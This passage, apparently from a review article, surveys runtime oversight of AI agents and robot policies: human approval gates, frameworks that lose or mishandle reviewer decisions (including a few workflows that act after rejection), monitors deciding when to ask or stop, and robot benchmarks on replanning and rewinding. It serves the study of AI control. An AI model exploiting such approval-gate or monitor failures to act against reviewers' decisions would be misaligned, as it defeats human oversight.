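| 134 other household tasks | 134 | 134 | 127 |
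| 585 tasks in simulated apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

Replacing the original program helped when it had a clear flaw. One program read 75 student records one at a time and hit its limit of 100 calls. After a reviewer replaced this loop with batched reads, the agent finished in 42 calls.

But a reviewer can also interrupt a good repair. In two failed attempts at one file-sorting task, the reviewer kept rewriting the program. When Ning and colleagues later let each rewrite run undisturbed, 49 of 71 rewrites from one attempt and 46 of 62 from the other reached the goal. Forbidding changes after the first revision did not help, however. Among 23 runs with at least one replacement, it lost three successes and gained none.

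### Frameworks that lose decisions

Two studies from November 2026 found that released software sometimes fails to carry out a reviewer's decision, particularly when it handles several approvals together. Deng and colleagues tested whether refused work stopped and approved work got done. The models themselves did well, completing 293 approved requests and carrying out none of the refused ones across 300 paired tests.

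The surrounding software was less reliable. When a combined reply approved two cancellations, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in each of three tasks with each of three models, but never when the approvals arrived separately. After a pause, the framework CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, though it carried out none of the 672 refused actions. Of 59 comparable public workflows for the automation tool n8n, four performed the action after the reviewer had rejected it.

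In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared per-call and batched review in 18 workflows built with Deep Agents, a LangChain framework. Per-call review applied the operator's response correctly in all nine of its workflows, while batched review failed in four of its nine, all on one of the execution routes they tested.

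Both studies used cases chosen as likely to expose faults, and many of the CrewAI runs were variations on the same 42 tasks. The counts don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use, but they do give operators a good reason to test their own software. An operator can test a pair of calls by approving both, then refusing both, then approving one and refusing the other, checking the files or accounts each time instead of relying on the log.

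### The first warning and the last chance to stop

A monitor also has to decide when to interrupt. For each unsafe run, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark the first step at which the risk is visible, s, the step that breaks the policy, b, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm, h. These always satisfy

$$s \le b \le h$$

Suppose the user has asked the agent to finish by deleting the branch, but the file it reads in the first call mentions unfinished work on that branch. The risk is visible from the second call, so s = 2. The deletion, which is the fourth call, is both the violation and the last point at which harm can be prevented, so b = h = 4. A reviewer who approves the whole batch at the start decides before the risk is visible.

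An agent can also break a rule before the last chance to prevent the harm. For example, it might copy private data into a draft against the rules, but nobody outside sees the data until the agent sends the draft two steps later.

StepSafe trains a monitor to continue, ask a question or stop, with rewards that depend on the stage.

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
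| Risk visible, policy not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Step that breaks the policy, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the example, the monitor should ask about the unfinished work at the second or third call and stop the agent no later than the fourth.

Gu and colleagues tested the larger of their two monitors on 1,260 recorded unsafe runs. It first intervened at the last useful step in 29.3% of them, a higher share than any other open monitor, and intervened too late or never in 10.9%. Stopping a step earlier can be better, because it prevents the same harm and leaves more time for a person to answer, though it loses some useful work. Across all five benchmarks, the monitor also interrupted about a quarter of safe runs and missed 21.7% of unsafe ones. GPT-5.6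 Sol, a general model without this training, interrupted 17.5% of safe runs and missed 18.0% of unsafe ones.

### Reviewing after each stage

Reviewing a whole run at the end gives the most evidence but comes too late to prevent wasted work. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a run in stages instead.

1. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans, and the system keeps the milestones that appear in most of them.
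2. When the agent reaches a milestone, the system scores the actions that led there. It uses simple rules where things are going well and language-model judges where the score is low or uncertain.
3. The system stops the run if the agent attempts a dangerous call, performs very poorly or goes 16 observations without progress.

Compared with whole-run review, this saved 17.74% of steps on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, and 8.40% on 39 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Shi and colleagues calculated these savings from recordings of complete runs by marking where the system would have stopped them. Stopping a run that was about to succeed also saves steps, so the figures don't measure how many stopped runs would have recovered.

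Dangerous calls accounted for 12.34 of the 17.74 percentage points, so the list of these calls is very important. The system writes this list itself. It included about three quarters of the dangerous calls on an expert's list, and about 8% of its entries were not on the expert's list.

### Will the intervention help?

Many gates choose a response from a risk score. *NEXUS* (2026), for example, uses a calibrated score and two thresholds to help decide whether to allow, confirm, revise or block a plan. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that even an accurate score can lead to the wrong choice, because it predicts what happens if the agent continues and not what happens if someone steps in. The value of an intervention i in situation x is

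$$\tau_i(x) = Q_i(x) - Q_{\text{continue}}(x)$$

where Q is the expected result of each choice, including its cost.

Suppose two agents each have an 82% chance of failing. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Continuing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 for either agent. If the stronger model would complete the first task 90% of the time, handing it off is worth 0.75 and is the best choice. If it would complete the second only 10% of the time, handing it off is worth −0.85 and quitting is better. A rule based only on the 82% can't make the right choice in both cases, and recalibrating the score doesn't help because both agents would still get the same number.

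Zhang and colleagues replayed agents to the same point in simulated household tasks and compared three choices: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. They measured *regret*, the value lost compared with the best of these choices. A monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. The same kind of monitor, given the same inputs but trained to predict the value of a handoff, had a regret of 0.094. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318.

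The advantage also held in 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while one based on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. But the gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. In the household tasks, the better controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately, on a scale where success scores 1.

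The argument applies less strongly to a gate that can only run or block a call. If blocking always prevents the harm, a known probability of harm p is enough, provided the operator can estimate the costs. With D for the damage and c for the cost of blocking a harmless call, the gate should block when

$$pD > (1-p)\,c$$

If a wrong email does 100 times as much damage as a needless block, the gate should block whenever the estimated probability that the email is wrong is above about 1%. Calibration matters a lot, because the gate would let through an email with a true risk of 5% if its estimated risk were 0.5%.

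Asking a person is different because they may not be able to tell whether the call is safe. A question about deleting the branch is much more useful after the tests have run than before, even if the risk score is the same. Measuring that difference requires trying both options from the same state, so the software must be able to replay or restore that state. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, trying both options roughly doubled the resources needed to collect training data. In a separate test with four possible actions, running a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the gain.

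## What experiments show about checking more often and cancelling earlier

Zhang and colleagues replayed household agents to the same point and then tried different options. Two recent robot benchmarks use a similar method. *LIBERO-MAX* changes the scene once while the robot is working and tests whether a smaller Q helps. *CALVIN-MAX* also tests the effect of discarding the queue or rewinding. Both give reasons to doubt that looking sooner or cancelling earlier generally helps, and in some tests doing so lowered success.

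### Why the runs must match up to the change

*LIBERO-MAX* tests how a change in the scene affects a robot, while ruling out earlier differences in the robot's approach as the cause of a failure. It records an undisturbed run, restarts from the same state and replays the recorded actions until the gripper comes near the object. It then changes the scene and returns control to the policy. Without the replay, a robot that failed after somebody moved a cup might have failed because it had already approached from a worse angle.

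Matching the runs also shows which outcomes the change affected. The success rate of MolmoAct2, the policy that succeeded most often after a change, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. The 13.4-point drop is the net result of 1,336 runs that went from success to failure and 264 that went from failure to success.

The replay has to be accurate, so *CALVIN-MAX* also replayed runs without changing anything. Of 293 such replays, 283 matched the original run exactly and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction.

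### A smaller Q did not remove the loss

*LIBERO-MAX* contains 8,000 pairs of runs, 1,000 for each of eight changes. Three changes move the target, move its destination or put an obstacle in the way. The others shift the camera, add image noise, change the lighting, change the colours or add irrelevant objects to the scene. Each change stays in place once it is made.

All fourteen policies did worse after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. SmolVLA's loss was the smallest, but this is misleading because it succeeded in only 26.1% of undisturbed runs and failed in more than half of those after the change. Moving the target caused the largest drop for eleven of the policies.

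The developers then varied Q for four policies on 800 of the pairs. Each cell shows the success rate (%) without and with the change.

| Policy | Q = 2 | Q = 4 | Q = 8 | Q = 12 | Q = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA (H = Q) | 21.9 → 10.8 | 40.0 → 19.0 | 52.4 → 29.5 | 57.6 → 34.6 | 60.4 → 39.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 (H = Q) | 61.2 → 41.9 | 66.2 → 48.2 | 69.2 → 51.4 | 65.5 → 53.2 | 66.1 → 50.8 |
| π0.5 (H = 10) | 74.1 → 61.1 | 77.2 → 64.1 | 80.0 → 67.2 | not possible | not possible |
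| Fast-WAM (H = 32) | 38.2 → 18.2 | 47.4 → 25.0 | 47.6 → 28.0 | 46.8 → 26.4 | 43.9 → 25.9 |

In all 18 settings, the success rate after the change was 11.1 to 23.0 points below the undisturbed rate. After the change, every policy did worst at Q = 2, the setting with the most frequent observations.

X-VLA's results show that the size of the loss alone is a poor measure of performance. The loss was smallest at Q = 2, but only because the policy rarely succeeded at that setting. At Q = 16, the policy lost more points than at Q = 2 but still completed the task almost four times as often.

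The X-VLA and GR00T N1.7 rows are also hard to interpret because H changed along with Q, so at Q = 2 each policy planned only two actions at a time. X-VLA normally plans 30. Its poor result at Q = 2 could come from planning such short chunks, from looking so often, or from both. A cleaner test would keep H at 30 and vary only Q.

H was fixed for the other two policies, and both still improved between Q = 2 and Q = 8, π0.5 by 6.1 points and Fast-WAM by 9.8, so the confound can't explain the whole pattern. Even in these rows, however, Q also affects how the robot moves before the change, so the columns do not start from identical situations.

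### How many stale actions the robots carried out

If a change can come at any point in a chunk with equal probability, between 0 and Q − 1 old actions are still waiting, and the average is

$$\frac{Q-1}{2}$$

*LIBERO-MAX* recorded the real number for six policies at their normal settings.

| Policy | Q | Median stale actions | Mean | (Q − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.02 | 2.0 |
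| VLA-JEPA | 7 | 3 | 2.96 | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 4 | 3.59 | 3.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8 | 4 | 3.60 | 3.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 16 | 7 | 7.24 | 7.5 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 16 | 7 | 7.47 | 7.5 |

The simple formula is accurate to within 0.3 actions. At 20 Hz, seven stale actions take 0.35 s. Lowering Fast-WAM's Q from 16 to 2 would, by this formula, cut the average number of stale actions from 7.5 to 0.5, but its success rate after a change fell from 25.9% to 18.2%.

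Stale actions can't be the only cause of failure. In a separate test, the developers shifted the camera either before the robot started or partway through the task. They found 84 cases in which a policy succeeded with no shift and with an early shift but failed with a late one. In all 84, the policy received a new observation after the late shift, and in 13 the robot carried out no stale actions.

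Correcting the observation can improve success without changing Q. When software cleaned noisy images before each call to X-VLA and Q stayed at 30, success after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% in 300 cases.

### Three runs separate the change from its timing

When the scene changes halfway through a task, a robot still has actions queued from before the change, but it has also made some progress. *CALVIN-MAX* uses three runs to separate the effect of the change's timing from the difficulty of the changed scene. Each task is a chain of five instructions, and the runs are identical until the instruction with the change begins.

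- In the Base run, nothing changes.
- In the Pre run, the change is in place when the instruction begins.
- In the Mid run, the same change arrives while the robot is moving.

If Y is the success rate on that instruction, the total effect splits exactly into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{Mid}} - Y_{\text{Base}} = (Y_{\text{Pre}} - Y_{\text{Base}}) + (Y_{\text{Mid}} - Y_{\text{Pre}})$$

The total loss in success combines the effect of working in the changed scene with the effect of when the change happens. In the camera-shift test, for instance, X-VLA succeeded in 82.8% of Base runs (no shift), 49.4% of Pre runs (shifted from the start) and 63.8% of Mid runs (shifted midway). Having the new view from the start lowered success by 33.4 points, but success was 14.4 points higher when the shift came midway, which left a total loss of 19.0 points.

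The developers settled their main hypotheses using a smaller set of cases, then ran each of ten policies on 1,526 held-out cases. Every policy's success rate fell in the Mid runs, by 4.4 to 9.9 points over the eight changes that the benchmark shares with *LIBERO-MAX*. These losses look smaller partly because cases in which the change could not take place count as unchanged.

The effect of timing depended on the type of change. Changes to what the robot sees, such as noise or a new camera angle, lowered scores by 5.4 fewer points when they arrived midway than when they were there from the start. Timing had no detectable effect for changes to the scene or the robot itself, such as moving the target or pushing the arm. The estimate was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 0.9, so a small loss is still possible.

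### Discarding the queue and rewinding the robot

Two more runs test why a late visual change helps. One discards the queued actions at the moment of the change, so the policy has to plan from the altered view. The other discards them too, then moves the arm back to where it was when the instruction began and resets the policy's memory to that point, but keeps the altered view.

Rewinding did worse than carrying on for every policy, by 3.0 to 20.4 percentage points. For the six policies with a queue, the table shows how many of those points came from discarding the queue and how many came from then moving the arm and memory back.

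| Policy | Q | Total loss from rewinding | From discarding the queue | From returning the arm and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 20 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| FLOWER | 10 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| MoDE | 10 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| UniVLA | 12 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| π0.5 | 5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 15.3 |

Discarding the queue of remaining actions accounted for 4.7 of the 6.2 points X-VLA lost, so cancelling those actions made success less likely. Only X-VLA and FLOWER clearly lost points from discarding the queue; for the other four policies with a queue, the 95% interval included zero. The remaining four policies plan again after every action and have no queue, but rewinding still lowered their success rates by 4.0 to 8.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore usually came from the progress the robot had already made.

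X-VLA's split may not hold in other conditions. In a small follow-up with image noise twice as strong, discarding its queue had no effect on average, while returning the arm and memory lowered performance by 11.4 points.

Rewinding hurt performance partly because the robot had to repeat its work within the original step limit. This matters most for 3D Diffuser Actor, which had 360 steps per instruction here but 1,200 in its published evaluation. A follow-up check suggests that the lost steps account for about 11 points of its 20.4-point loss. Rewinding a physical robot would take longer, because the simulator moved the arm back instantly.

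### When the old plan is better than a new one

The queued actions can help because the policy planned them before the image became corrupted. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 points where corruption began. They measured how far the unused part of the old chunk and a new chunk each were from what the policy would have planned from a clean image. The median distance was 0.643 for the old chunk and 1.294 for the new one.

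Their method, SALT, makes use of this difference.

1. At each policy call, a gate checks whether the visual features have changed sharply since the last one.
2. If they have, the method briefly trains a small part of the policy to reproduce the unused actions from the current image.
3. The updated policy generates the chunk again, and the robot runs the first part of it.
4. The unused part of this new chunk becomes the training target at the next call.

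Across five kinds of image corruption, SALT raised average success from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. Training the policy on its own current prediction instead of the old plan gave 42.9% and 56.8%, so the gain came from using the old plan, not from extra training alone. On a real robot, SALT raised average task progress from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

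If somebody moves the cup, the old plan leads to the wrong place, and training the policy to reproduce it would probably make things worse. Lee and colleagues tested only disruptions to the images.

### After an object moves

The evidence so far is weak that cancelling helps after a physical change, which is when one would expect it to help most. *CALVIN-MAX* tested this with FLOWER on 130 cases in which physical changes had lowered success by 8.5 points. Discarding the queued actions at the exact moment of the change recovered 2.3 of those points, with an interval from −2.3 to 7.1.

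They also built a gate that had to detect the change on its own. Every two steps it queried the policy again, and it replaced the queued actions if the new ones differed too much from them. It recovered 1.5 points after physical changes and lost 1.8 after visual ones, and neither result is clearly different from zero. The extra queries made undisturbed runs take about five times as long. FLOWER runs only ten actions per call, so a policy with a longer queue might benefit more.

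The gain may have been small because most failures don't seem to come from the robot following an outdated plan. After the target moved, the gripper usually turned towards the new position within a few steps, and it passed close to the old one in only 27 of 150 failed runs.

Revising the instruction was the only change that clearly did more harm when made midway through a run than when in place from the start. The midway revision lowered success by 9.4 points in comparison, based on 230 exploratory cases. Only four of the 38 failed runs finished the old task instead of the new one.

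### Why selective interventions can still help

These results do not contradict the gains from VLA-Corrector, Rewind-IL or EOCV, because those systems intervene for different reasons and in different situations.

The tests in *CALVIN-MAX* discarded the queue after every visual change, even if the old plan still worked. Pan and colleagues discard it only after a lasting mismatch and then steer the replacement. EOCV stops a batch of tool calls when a result differs from what the agent expected.

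The faults differ too. In Rewind-IL's disturbed runs, an operator interfered until a step failed, so the robot had little progress left to lose. After a change of camera angle, the robot may still be making good progress toward finishing.

Finally, Rewind-IL returns to a checkpoint that resembles the current scene, often partway through the task. The benchmark's rewind always goes back to the start of the instruction, where the policy receives the same corrupted view with less time left.

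By the earlier formula, cF − bS, the effect of rewinding depends on how many runs would otherwise fail. Suppose a rewind rescues 70% of the runs that would fail and spoils 10% of those that would succeed. If 80% of runs would otherwise fail, the success rate rises by 54 percentage points. If only 12% would fail, roughly FLOWER's rate after a change, the success rate falls by 0.4 points.

A policy can also learn when a new observation is worthwhile. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) describes a method that decides action by action how much of a chunk to run and learns from whether the task succeeds. On a real robot, the method raised the success rate from 74% to 92% on one task and from 44% to 84% on another, and took less time overall than the fixed values of Q.

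*CALVIN-MAX* suggests testing a response that keeps the robot's progress when only the view is corrupted and drops it when an object has moved. A monitor would have to distinguish these two cases, and a simple measure of disagreement between chunks cannot do that because new chunks differ from old ones in both.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark measures harm. A robot that knocks over a glass and then completes its task counts as a success, and one that stops safely counts as a failure. An operator who mainly wants to prevent injuries could therefore reasonably cancel a chunk even if that lowers the success rate.

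Both benchmarks are also entirely simulated. They measure delay in actions, and they don't test how a real arm slows down or joins a new chunk to its current motion. Each run has only one sudden change, usually just before a grasp, so the results provide little evidence about slow drift or repeated disturbances.

Nobody supervises the runs in these benchmarks, so they cannot show whether handing control to a person would have worked better than replanning. In *CALVIN-MAX*, one author reviewed 400 changed scenes and judged 398 still feasible, but this checked the test cases, not whether a person could have intervened usefully.

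A disturbance can have lasting effects even when the policy completes the current instruction, so checking only whether that instruction succeeded would miss them. In *CALVIN-MAX*, policies that completed the affected instruction were 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one than in the undisturbed run.

### A fair comparison

No published test compares all the main ways to intervene under the same conditions. Such a test would need at least these options.

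| Option | Robot | Tool-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a schedule | fixed Q, both long and short | fixed batch size, both large and small |
| Cancel after an alarm | discard the remaining actions | discard the remaining calls |
| Repair after an alarm | change the path or speed | edit the next call |
| Go back after an alarm | return to a checkpoint | restore saved files |
| Ask a person | hand over control | request approval |

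The test could then proceed as follows.

1. **Use one frozen policy with a fixed H.** Settings that affect each call should stay fixed too. In a study of SmolVLA with H = 50, Téllez Fernández (2026), in *Refinement vs. Replanning*, found that increasing the number of denoising steps from two to five lowered success from 139 to 122 of 160 attempts at Q = 2.
2. **Give every option the same faults.** Each run should replay the same actions up to the fault. The set should include faults that ruin the plan, faults that leave it usable, gradual changes and runs with no fault.
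3. **Match the false-alarm rate.** Each monitor could, for example, interrupt 5% of undisturbed episodes. Otherwise a monitor may look better only because it raises more alarms.
4. **Match the computation.** The total should include the monitor's checks, discarded chunks and failed attempts.
5. **Test the trigger and the response separately.** Each response should run at the moment of the fault, after the monitor's alarm and at random times. If random timing works equally well, the monitor adds nothing.

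Giving the baseline as much compute as the monitored system can change the baseline a great deal. Suppose a task lasts 200 steps, a policy call uses one unit of compute and a check uses 0.1. With Q = 25, the robot makes eight policy calls. Checking every five steps adds four units and one early replan adds one more, for a total of 13. A fixed Q of 16 also uses 13 units, so the monitored system should have to beat Q = 16 as well as Q = 25.

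In Téllez Fernández's experiments, SmolVLA with two denoising steps succeeded in 137, 139 and 138 of 160 attempts at Q = 1, 2 and 5, while the arithmetic per attempt fell from 83.3 to 41.1 to 16.1 trillion operations. This comparison was not planned in advance and does not establish that the three values of Q are equally good. Computing time must be measured separately, because halving the denoising steps from ten to five cut the arithmetic by 8.9% but the time by 40.5%.

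The number of model calls used for monitoring can vary even more. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that checking every five steps with a vision-language model took 57 to 110 calls per episode, compared with 0.2 to 2.0 when the system called the model only after a problem with progress.

The results should cover four things, separately for each type of fault:

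- **Success:** with and without faults, including how many failures the intervention rescued and how many successes it spoiled. *CereVLA* (2026) reports a trade-off between recovery and harm of this kind for corrections to a robot's actions.
- **Delay:** the time from the fault to the first changed command, and the time that interventions add to undisturbed runs.
- **Harm:** collisions, excessive force, damaged objects and irreversible tool calls, even in runs that succeed.
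- **Cost:** computation, policy calls and the operator's time, including time spent waiting.

A test that changes only one chunk can miss effects that build up over a task. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) describes restoring a simulator to a saved state, running one simplified chunk and then letting the policy continue normally. This led to failure in 386 of 10,240 runs, compared with 416 for the full chunk. But simplifying every chunk in the same way lowered success for another policy.

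Matched runs also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose two options both succeed about 70% of the time and have different outcomes in 10% of matched pairs. Measuring the difference in their success rates to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 960 pairs. Without matching, it would take about 4,000 runs of each option.
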